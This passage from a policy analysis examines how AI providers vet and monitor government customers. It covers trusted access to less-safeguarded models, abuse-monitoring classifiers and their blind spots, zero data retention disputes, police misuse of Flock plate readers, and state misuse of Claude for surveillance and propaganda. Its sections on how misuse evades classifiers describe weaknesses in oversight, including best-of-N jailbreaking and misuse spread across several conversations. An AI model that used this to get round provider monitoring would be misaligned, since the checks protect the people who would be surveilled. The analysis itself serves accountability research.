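Anthropic has since listed a wider range of uses. According to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*, US defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations, and modelling and simulation. In its contracts with the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, the company refuses two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Operational planning is hard to classify as foreign intelligence analysis. The cyber operations may be purely defensive, so the 2024 restriction on malicious ones could still hold. The public descriptions are too general to show whether Anthropic has signed broader exceptions or reads the old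 ones generously.

OpenAI's equivalent is "OpenAI-approved use", under which it may grant any partner, including companies, "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". For national security and law enforcement customers, the July 2026 principles set limits that apply "regardless of the partner". OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgement and accountability, or uses that evade the law or oversight.

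Within those limits, the principles allow much that the public policy prohibits. Ordinary customers may not use OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons, but approved military customers may use them in offensive operations, including for targeting. OpenAI gives "heightened scrutiny" to systems that automate much of the targeting process. It also rules out domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". The principles might therefore allow bulk monitoring if a legislature authorised it and attached a few constraints, unless the agency used it to retaliate against people for exercising their rights or to disadvantage them because of sensitive traits.

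Google's 2024 policy also allowed exceptions, including where substantial public benefits outweighed the harm. An "any lawful use" clause goes further than any of these arrangements because the law is the only limit on use.

### Trusted access

Unlike a government exception, which changes what a customer may do, trusted access changes what the model will do for the customer. It gives vetted customers capabilities, or weaker safeguards, that the public does not get. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both and describes three routes to Mythos: a Cyber Verification Program, a Life Sciences Verification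 Program, and a security product for enterprise customers. An organisation that does only general office or software work cannot get Mythos.

The split exists because security work is dual use. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills a team needs to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. The company's general models therefore "block most cyber work", which stops some criminals but also obstructs the people defending hospitals and banks.

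The cyber programme has had three tiers since October. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), describes how they differ:

- Defense Access covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can get it.
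- Specialized Access is the third tier. The model blocks less at each higher tier, and the identity checks and security requirements grow stricter.

Participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Those with Defense Access also have until 15 December 2026 to adopt login methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys. These changes are a sensible response to key thefts like the one linked to ShinyHunters, because an attacker who stole access to Mythos would get a model with fewer safeguards. Most of these requirements protect the customer's account from outsiders, and only the retained data helps Anthropic notice misuse by the customer.

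Governments are among the vetted customers. Anthropic announced at the end of November that verified US public sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). The US government has also influenced who else gets such models. Moon reported in June that Anthropic was restoring selected organisations' access to Mythos after the government gave permission (*Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026).

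OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), by July it had partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions. The company had also expanded access to the GPT-Rosalind model for selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence.

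Both schemes are based on the assumption that known customers are safer. This is largely right for criminals, since a ransomware gang would struggle to pass as a hospital's security team, and an approved firm that attacked someone would risk its access and reputation. But the provider approves an organisation, whose individual employees then use the system. Suppose, hypothetically, that a provider approves 500 organisations and each gives access to 40 employees. If one employee in 5,000 would abuse that access, the provider should expect four abusers among the 20,000 people with access. Catching them depends heavily on their employers' own controls.

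A government's defensive team may use Mythos to find a serious flaw in widely used software, as its application said it would. The team can then report the flaw to the manufacturer or pass it to colleagues who break into foreign networks. The request to the model is the same in both cases, and the provider has no part in the decision.

### Human rights due diligence

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, already give businesses a standard for investigating buyers in more depth. Under the principles, which are not binding law, every company should carry out due diligence by assessing how its business might harm people's rights, acting on what it finds, tracking the results and reporting on them. This responsibility extends to harm that a company did not cause but that is directly linked to its products through a business relationship.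 If a ministry uses a provider's model to pick out protesters, the provider would normally have at least this kind of link to any resulting harm.

For the interior ministry, the provider would have to look beyond sanctions lists and find out whether the force has spied on journalists or opposition parties, whether courts can and do stop it, who will operate the system, and whether people the system wrongly flags can find out and complain. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also consult those who may be affected, which here would mean local lawyers, journalists or minority groups as well as the ministry's officials. If the provider finds a risk, it should use its leverage to reduce the risk, for example by excluding certain databases or requiring audits. If it has too little leverage and cannot gain more, it should consider ending the relationship.

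The OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, revised in 2023, take the same approach and make clearer that it covers harm from customers' use of a product. Each government that adheres to them must run a contact point where people can bring complaints against companies, though it cannot impose fines. The US State Department applied the UN principles to surveillance exports in 2020. Its voluntary guidance advises sellers to examine a foreign agency's human rights record and the local surveillance laws, and to consider whether the agency might pass the product on.

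Some large providers have published human rights assessments. Google released one in 2019 on a tool that recognises celebrities' faces. In 2023 Microsoft released one, by the law firm Foley Hoag, on cloud and AI technology it licenses to US public bodies. Neither shows how the company judged a particular buyer, because Google's covers a product and Microsoft's covers a whole class of customers.

OpenAI's principles come closer to an assessment of individual buyers, since they require OpenAI to consider oversight and human rights in the partner's country. OpenAI compares its decisions to "case law" that will make the principles clearer over time. Courts usually publish case law so that outsiders can spot inconsistent decisions, but OpenAI promises to share its precedents only "with the company", subject to legal and security duties. Anthropic committed in 2024 to evaluating its government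 partnerships and their impacts regularly, but did not commit to publishing the results.

### Publishing the exceptions

Providers could publish every exception they grant to governments, listing the type of agency, the rule relaxed, the use allowed, the safeguards required and the date. An entry might record that a defence agency may use a model to suggest targets if an officer approves each strike. Citizens could then see that the public policy does not apply to that agency, and legislators would know what to ask about.

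Publishing the contracts would also make companies' claims easier to test. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Readers could check the comparison with Anthropic only by reading both contracts.

The main objection to publishing the exceptions that providers grant to agencies is secrecy. A detailed exception could reveal which agency has a new capability, what it is looking for or the model's limits, and an adversary could adapt. A provider may also break the law if it discloses classified terms. If only some providers published their exceptions, agencies that dislike scrutiny could buy from the others.

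The objection is strong for operations and technical details but much weaker for the rules themselves. An adversary learns almost nothing from knowing that an agency may not use a model for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI published three such limits for its classified contract, along with some of the contract's language, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. The Guiding Principles allow for the same distinction. Under them, companies should publish enough for outsiders to judge their response to a risk, without endangering people or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality.

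Providers could therefore publish the relaxed rules by default and withhold the operational details. If a rule itself is classified, the provider could still disclose how many such exceptions it has granted, and a court or legislative committee with security clearance could read the full text. If governments required this of every provider, an agency could not escape scrutiny by switching providers. Publication would not show whether an agency keeps to its terms, and vague wording would still hide a lot. For example, readers would learn little from a published ban on "unauthorized" surveillance unless they knew what the law authorises.

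## What a provider can see of its customers' use

A provider can enforce a ban on mass domestic surveillance only if it can tell when a customer breaks the ban. If an interior ministry's analysts used ordinary subscriptions, the provider could look up everything they had typed, but it might see nothing if they ran the same model on a classified network.

### How abuse monitoring works

In abuse monitoring, a provider uses automated and human checks to look for violations of its usage policy. It usually starts with classifiers, which score each prompt and output for dangers such as malware or weapons advice. If a score exceeds a certain threshold, the system blocks the reply or flags the conversation.

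Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time fail to catch misuse that a user spreads over several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an honest researcher. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

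Providers therefore also link conversations. In 2025, Anthropic described hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer can then see what an account has been doing over weeks without reading every line.

The account itself provides other clues, such as the payment card, the phone number, the login location and the volume of traffic. These are most useful against thieves, because a stolen API key often produces traffic from an unfamiliar place or at odd hours. Analysts who log in from a ministry's offices, on an account the ministry pays for by invoice, look normal on all these measures whatever they are doing.

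Human reviewers then read some of the flagged material and decide whether the provider should act. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged material from its strongest models, and a tamper-proof log records each time they open a conversation.

Outside tips can start an investigation when the provider's own systems have flagged nothing, as happened at Microsoft after the newspaper report on the Israeli ministry. Journalists and victims often know what happened to people after the model produced its answer, which the provider's records rarely show.

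### Rare violations among millions of conversations

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations in a month, and 100 of them are violations. Its classifier detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations. All figures in this example are invented.

- True flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one flag in 112 is correct. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take 840 hours and would not reveal the ten violations that the classifier missed. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of correct flags only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would increase that share to about 8%, although a classifier tuned to flag less usually misses more violations.

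Linking conversations from the same account helps much more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with 100 conversations each, and five accounts each commit 20 violations. If reviewers open only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly see all five guilty accounts. If false alarms are random, they will also see about 15 innocent ones, so about a quarter of the accounts they open will be guilty.

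A provider can count flags without keeping any text, but it needs the text to review earlier conversations that looked harmless at the time, as in Houze's example.

False alarms, however, are more common among customers who deal with alarming material every day, such as a hospital's poisons unit, a bank's fraud team or a police force. Suppose that 50 accounts do such work honestly and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their conversations. About 44 of them would reach three flags in a month, far outnumbering the five guilty accounts. Reviewers would soon learn that flags on a police force's account usually come from ordinary police work, which would make it easier for them to miss a force that was misusing the model.

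### Misuse that reads like office work

A 90% detection rate is also far too optimistic for misuse by an institution. A health ministry tracing an outbreak might ask a model to match a list of names against train bookings and pick out people who often travel together. A security ministry could send an identical prompt to find out who organises protests. Whether the request is misuse depends on who is on the list, whether a court approved the search and what officials do with the result. If the classifier caught only 5% of such violations, the provider would get five true flags among 10,000 false ones, and a reviewer who opened one of the five might reasonably dismiss it.

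Software work is also hard to judge. A contractor building a surveillance platform mostly asks for help with databases, maps and login pages. A provider that links summaries of these requests may discover that they are all for a system that tracks phones, but the summaries won't show whether the client has a warrant for each phone.

Providers catch some of this misuse. Anthropic's September threat report covers the Malian surveillance platform and the Iranian propaganda offices, as well as commercial spyware vendors. But the company describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

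A provider has the advantage of knowing what an approved customer promised to do. If OpenAI had approved the ministry to translate seized documents and the ministry's analysts began ranking travellers, a summary of the account's activity would show the change without anyone having to guess at motives. But the provider would need access to the conversations, or at least to a description of them.

### Five arrangements

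The table sets out what a provider can usually see, from the most visible arrangement to the least.

| Arrangement | What is stored | Who can read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Conversations and account details | The provider's automated systems and, in limited cases, its staff | Usually until the user deletes them, plus about 30 days |
| Business API | Prompts and outputs | The provider's automated systems and, after a flag, approved reviewers | Often 30 days |
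| Zero data retention | No prompts or outputs, with narrow exceptions; sometimes classifier results | Nobody at the provider, apart from the exceptions | Text only while the request runs |
| Resale through another company's cloud | Whatever the cloud company's rules require | The cloud company or nobody; usually not the developer | Set by the cloud company, or by the developer for some models |
| Classified or customer-run system | Whatever the customer decides | The customer, and cleared provider staff if the contract allows | The customer decides |

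An API is the connection through which a customer's own software calls a model. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API conversations for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Flagged material can be kept longer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic can keep it for up to two years.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs, with some exceptions. Anthropic offers ZDR to some business customers, subject to approval, but may keep data where needed "to comply with law or combat misuse". It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Neither company offers ZDR to consumers, so a provider can see more of a private individual's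 use than that of a bank or ministry that has negotiated ZDR.

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Anthropic's terms ordinarily give it no access to the customer's prompts or outputs. Anthropic has to rely on the cloud company to notice misuse, even though the customer agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. However, for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", Anthropic may retain and review data on any platform, even if the customer was previously promised zero data retention.

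On an agency's classified network, provider staff without security clearance cannot read the conversations, so the provider depends on what the agency lets a few cleared employees see. When a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer receives no usage data, not even a count of requests.

### Opting out on the large clouds

Under Microsoft's 2025 rules for OpenAI models on Azure, the company could store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and authorised employees could read flagged ones. Customers that met extra eligibility criteria could apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ended the storage and human review. Microsoft gave highly sensitive data and legal duties as reasons to apply.

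AWS's 2025 documentation described abuse detection on Amazon Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or outputs. Google logged prompts if its automated systems suspected a violation, but exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts, which large organisations tend to have. Other customers could ask for an exemption.

Microsoft's and Google's criteria for less scrutiny favour established organisations that handle sensitive data and spend heavily on their services, so a security ministry is among the customers most likely to qualify.

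For covered models, Anthropic's own rules now apply on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Azure. By default, a customer on Bedrock or Google Cloud has to turn on data retention, and the data stays with the cloud company. On Azure, a customer with zero data retention needs a separate subscription.

### Why hospitals, banks and law firms object

Organisations with nothing to hide have good reasons to keep a provider's staff away from their conversations. A law firm's notes may be privileged, a bank's may contain information that could move share prices, and a drug company's may include patients' reactions to a medicine. Strict rules govern who may see such material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of the customers the company consulted accepted the value of human review but wanted their own trained and cleared people to do it. When a customer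 lets another company hold sensitive data, it also has to notify its own clients and update their contracts.

Stored conversations can leak, and a court can demand them. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never kept their data.

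Confidentiality can also protect people from powerful institutions. If a defence lawyer uses an AI model to prepare a case against the interior ministry and the provider keeps the conversation, the ministry could try to obtain it. A blanket ban on zero data retention (ZDR) would take confidentiality away from the lawyer as well as the ministry.

### The 2026 dispute over data retention

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and required customers to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. These organisations could keep ZDR for older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* originally allowed employees to read a conversation only if the company's systems flagged it for potential serious harm or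 the customer asked in writing. The current version gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when employees can review conversations, so customers know less about what might lead to a review.

Some customers refused to accept the retention rule. According to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, Microsoft reportedly told employees that its lawyers were evaluating the rule, which in effect restricted their use of Fable 5. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that many businesses declined the model. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined it, as it would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests. In an August risk report, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but admitted that it could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

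On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on machines that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can decide whether to enforce its rules. The customer gets the full alert and may share the conversation to appeal. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

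The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its own rule. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers, and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describe how it works:

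1. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse the stored conversations for signs of misuse across many requests.
3. If they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the case, reads the relevant transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

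No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the detection and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform is still to come.

Eligible customers may use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications, while everyone else remains under the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this exception as a temporary arrangement that the company may withdraw, for instance in response to misuse.

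Both companies promise that their staff cannot read the data, but their software still has to read it. The DeepLearning.AI article pointed out in early September that neither company had explained how this would work, disclosed its criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the approach is feasible, because security teams have long worked from indirect signals, but that verification is the hard part.

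It is hard to tell from public evidence how much misuse the 30-day rule has caught or deterred. Anthropic's September threat report contains only one case involving a Fable or Mythos model, an illicit attempt to copy its abilities by training on its outputs. But Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period covered, and it has stronger safeguards than the older models.

### When the customer is the suspect

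EFS suits a bank that wants to detect a stolen key, a dishonest trader or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. The bank's security team knows much better than Anthropic does what the trader is supposed to be working on.

If the bank's management ordered the misuse, however, the Safety Case goes to people who work for those managers. They can report that it was a false alarm, and Anthropic's staff can't verify this without access to the transcripts. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement praises having "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected", but such control is much less reassuring when the customer is a secret police force than when it is a bank's security department.

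OpenAI's design is somewhat better here because the company receives the category and severity of each alert. If the same serious alert kept recurring, OpenAI could ask the customer for an explanation, though it could not prove what the customer had done. Anthropic could look for patterns in what its customers report, and its usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to those customers. Either company could suspend a customer that gave poor answers, but it would have weaker evidence than if it held the logs.

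These systems may also not be designed to detect the harms that institutions are most likely to cause. Anthropic's announcement lists offensive cyber capabilities, biological capabilities and stolen credentials as signs of serious misuse. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits surveillance and propaganda, so a ministry that used Claude to rank protesters might never generate a Safety Case.

Customer-held logs have one clear advantage over ordinary ZDR, which is that they leave a record that a court, an inspector or a whistleblower might obtain. But victims of surveillance may take months to learn of it, and the logs would be gone by then if the customer kept them for only 30 days, the period the DeepLearning.AI article gives for EFS. The customer also holds the encryption keys and sets the access rules, so investigators would depend on its honesty unless someone else could confirm that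 the record was complete.

A contract could reduce this dependence by requiring the customer to keep the transcripts behind every Safety Case for several years, send the provider each case's category and severity, and let an outside auditor read a sample. For a bank, the auditor could be a firm already cleared to see confidential records, which would meet the objection to review by the provider's staff. For the interior ministry, the auditor would have to be independent of the minister, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, but in some countries no such body has the power to demand the logs.

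## Government agencies as customers

US police departments that use Flock Safety's licence plate cameras can see a log of every search their officers make. The departments are responsible for checking the log themselves, and many did little of this before 2026. They are public bodies with signed contracts, and courts and city councils can punish them. They therefore fit the threat model better than the foreign security services that appear in AI companies' threat reports.

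### Police officers on a licence plate network

Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras since 2017. Image recognition software reads the plate of each passing car, even at night or in heavy rain, and records what the car looks like. An officer can type in a plate to see where the car has been, ask for an alert whenever it passes a camera, or search by description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. Officers don't need a warrant for any of this. Their departments agree by contract to use the system only for "bona fide investigations" of crime.

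The misuse usually consists of looking up a plate, so AI plays a limited part in it. Police officers also searched older databases for private reasons, including the FBI's criminal records. An older database might give an officer someone's address, but Flock's shows where that person's car was last night. The cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month, far more than people could record by hand.

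*How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing license plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. By late September, the Post's count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents, but it also counts camera errors and incidents involving other makers' cameras, and the institute is suing two cities over their plate readers.

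Flock says that misusers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. One hundred misusers would be about one user in 1,400, more than three times the rate of one in 5,000 assumed in the earlier example about trusted access. That count leaves out everyone who has not been caught. However, a few of the hundred used other companies' systems, and the cases span several years.

The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, allegedly used Flock, a license plate reader system, to look up the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The former girlfriend found out when he texted her that he had used the system. He claimed to have looked only once, but she later found the true number on a website that collects published search logs. She did not feel safe going to the police force he led, and a judge refused her a restraining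 order because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing. Prosecutors charged the chief with stalking and misuse of a plate reader, but he died before the trial.

Penalties vary widely. A California court sentenced a former deputy to six years in prison for a stalking campaign that included Flock searches. In Jerome County, Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day and said he was testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general did not prosecute, saying that misusing a plate reader is not itself a crime in Idaho. The sheriff was easy to identify, but his expected penalty was close to zero because the attorney general saw no criminal law he could enforce against him.

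### How the searches came to light

Journalists at the Post used public information to find that one Indianapolis police officer appeared to have searched 3,759 times in ten months for vehicles used by his wife and two acquaintances. The department, which had not regularly audited its officers' searches, then examined the whole system and found more abuse. In September, prosecutors charged five officers. *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers* (Parks, 2026) quotes the police chief as saying that their conduct "crossed into criminal" territory.

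Reporters also prompted investigations in Florida and Illinois after noticing plates that officers had searched for hundreds of times. In Chesterfield County, Virginia, colleagues reported an intelligence investigator. The logs had been available all along but were not very informative. The Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of the reasons given for 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia. Nobody noticed that one officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" as a reason.

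In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, an optional tool that looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one plate. Croft (2026) reports in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* that arrests and dismissals followed in Georgia. Savannah fired six police employees after the tool flagged possible misuse, and the city's mayor said that "the safeguards worked". DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit but did not dismiss or charge any of them.

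The mayor is right that software can find an officer who checks on an ex-wife twelve times a day, because few real investigations look like that. It would be much less likely to detect a department tracking protest organisers. Those searches would cover many plates during working hours and might all belong to an open case, so the record would resemble ordinary police work. The published cases therefore mostly involve personal obsession, which may be only the most visible kind of misuse.

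### Agencies that break the rules

Some cases involve agencies' official work. Since 2023, Illinois has prohibited sharing plate reader data with police who are investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. In August 2025, the state's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that his office had audited a sample of 12 local police agencies and found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) access to Illinois data. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) describes this access as a violation of state law. According to *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), Giannoulias' office also said that Flock's leaders had been unaware of the company's pilot programme with CBP.

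Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) wrote that Flock had run limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, partly to combat human trafficking. The company paused its federal pilots nationwide.

It is hard to say who misused the system here. CBP was a known public body, but Flock had given it access, and the public accounts do not establish whether CBP staff knew about the Illinois restrictions, what they searched for or whether anyone was harmed. If the staff did not know about the restrictions, the error was mostly Flock's.

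Flock Safety's audit provides better evidence of misuse by agencies. The company says it revoked 47 agencies' access to Illinois data. Each had confirmed that it would follow Illinois law and had then run several searches for reasons the law forbids. Flock could identify these agencies because their users had typed the forbidden reasons into the system. It is unclear how many of the searches supervisors ordered.

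San Francisco's police also found that analysts at a network supporting other police forces had searched the city's Flock cameras on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. The police chief cut off a regional intelligence centre's access and began an internal review.

Other uses may harm people without breaking any rule. The digital rights group EFF analysed millions of Flock searches and concluded that agencies have gone well beyond specific criminal investigations because no warrant is required. EFF campaigns against such systems, and some of the searches it objects to may be legitimate, such as those for a missing person.

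Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared Flock with five other state AI systems, including the platform that Chinese police use in Xinjiang. They expected democracies and autocracies to differ greatly in the features that help authoritarian practices, but found such features in both, including gaps in regulation and users who ignored the rules on human oversight. The study is qualitative and covers only systems with enough public documentation, so it cannot show how common these features are.

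They also found that systems split among many organisations can escape oversight because responsibility is divided. This seems to apply to Flock. If a federal agency searches a small town's cameras, the town can blame the agency, the agency can point out that it had a valid login, and Flock can reply that its customers own the data.

### Flock's response

In August 2026, about a week after the Post's investigation, Flock announced stricter rules. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, set out the main changes:

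- By the end of the year, every police customer must use Audit Assistance.
- Officers must enter a case code for each search. They can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.
- If an officer's searches look abnormal, Flock will suspend the officer's access until the agency's administrator has reviewed them.
- Cities can choose which offences other agencies may search their cameras for, and so block immigration searches.
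- The default storage period falls from 30 days to seven, although existing customers keep their current periods.

Flock had offered case codes as an option since July 2025, and only about a third of its 7,000 police customers had turned on Audit Assistance. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), Langley told the Post he had hoped state and local lawmakers would make such features compulsory. He also told the BBC, in remarks quoted in *Too Little, Too Late*, that as head of a private company he had not known whether it was his job "to say how long data should be retained".

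Flock had the search logs and could have run the same checks years earlier, so its main obstacle was its reluctance to impose rules on the police departments that pay it. An AI provider whose customer has zero data retention, by contrast, might say it could not have seen the misuse.

Critics doubt that the new rules go far enough. Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that nobody has independently evaluated the audit tool, and Flock will not disclose what it counts as abnormal. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice objects that police officers will still decide whom to search for, a decision he wants judges to make. The Indianapolis prosecutor, Ryan Mears, said that many of the proposed safeguards "would not have prevented" what his county's officers did. A case code may show only that a case exists, so somebody still has to check that the plate is connected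 to it.

The suspensions are also weak in small towns, where the administrator who reviews a suspended account may be the police chief. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and deputy chief resigned over allegations that they had used Flock to track the chief's ex-wife. Langley hopes mayors and city managers will arrange outside supervision, but Flock's new rules do not require it.

Supporters of the cameras worry about restricting them too much. Flock says its system helps police investigate a million crimes a year. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who advises agencies and technology companies, warns that heavy restrictions could "chill the use" of plate readers altogether. Since the start of 2026, more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions have cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or turned off their cameras, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock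 cited in Rankin and Lauer (2026), *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*.

### Mali's surveillance platform

Flock's cameras do one job, so they only partly show what governments might do with a general-purpose model. Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's general cloud and AI services, and the US military's use of Claude led to a public dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's September threat report has the most detailed descriptions of state surveillance with a general-purpose model, but they concern states with weaker courts.

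The subscriber in Mali, probably a consultant based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude as the main engineer for Lakana 360, the intelligence service's platform. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person by voice after they change SIM cards, infer secret meetings, flag people who use encryption, and match individuals against the national biometric registry.

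Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. One component of Lakana 360 uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from this component, so an intelligence officer can request a dossier without showing any legal authority. The platform keeps the material indefinitely.

Claude wrote software for the platform but did not analyse anybody's calls. Other models, which run on the service's own computers, produce the dossiers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further engineering work with Claude but did not affect the finished platform. Flock, by comparison, can still lock out a police department after years of service because the department depends on Flock's machines.

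The case fits the threat model less well than Flock's, because the intelligence service never appeared on the account. If the service had applied for an account itself, Anthropic could at least have asked about its record. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists.

Anthropic does not explain how it found the account, and it has published no evidence that a Lakana 360 dossier led to an arrest. It also does not say whether officials asked to remove the warrant check or the consultant proposed removing it. The answer would affect how to divide the blame between them, but the people whose calls the platform records are in the same danger either way.

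### An influence operation linked to the UAE

Anthropic also banned an account whose single user ran a covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The company links the campaign "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The user gave Claude standing instructions that described the mission and named senior UAE officials as the intended readers of Claude's work.

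The campaign ran a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. It also set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for the state. The user had Claude draft testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, in the name of a real Sudanese human rights group and with no mention of the UAE. Other work included personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

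A government was thus using AI to interfere with the people who might hold it to account. Accountability, which is supposed to make a known customer safer than an anonymous one, depends on witnesses and investigators whom a state can impersonate or try to discredit.

The campaign's effects are uncertain. Anthropic writes in its case study that it cannot confirm whether the testimony or the dossiers reached their intended audiences. But it mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its list of general trends. If that refers to the same operation, the two passages conflict. Anthropic places the campaign in the third category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far influence operations spread. It saw activity on several social media platforms but no proof of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

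Anthropic found the account through its own investigations, and the evidence linking it to the UAE comes largely from material in the account, which outsiders cannot inspect. The user's employer is also unclear, because an official, a contractor or a consultant hoping to sell the work could have named senior officials as the intended readers. Anthropic presumably had other reasons for its high confidence.

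### Chinese and Iranian state offices

The misuse of Claude by state offices in China and Iran shows what a security bureaucracy wants from a general-purpose model, although those offices were not approved customers.

| User, according to Anthropic | Work done with Claude |
|---|---|
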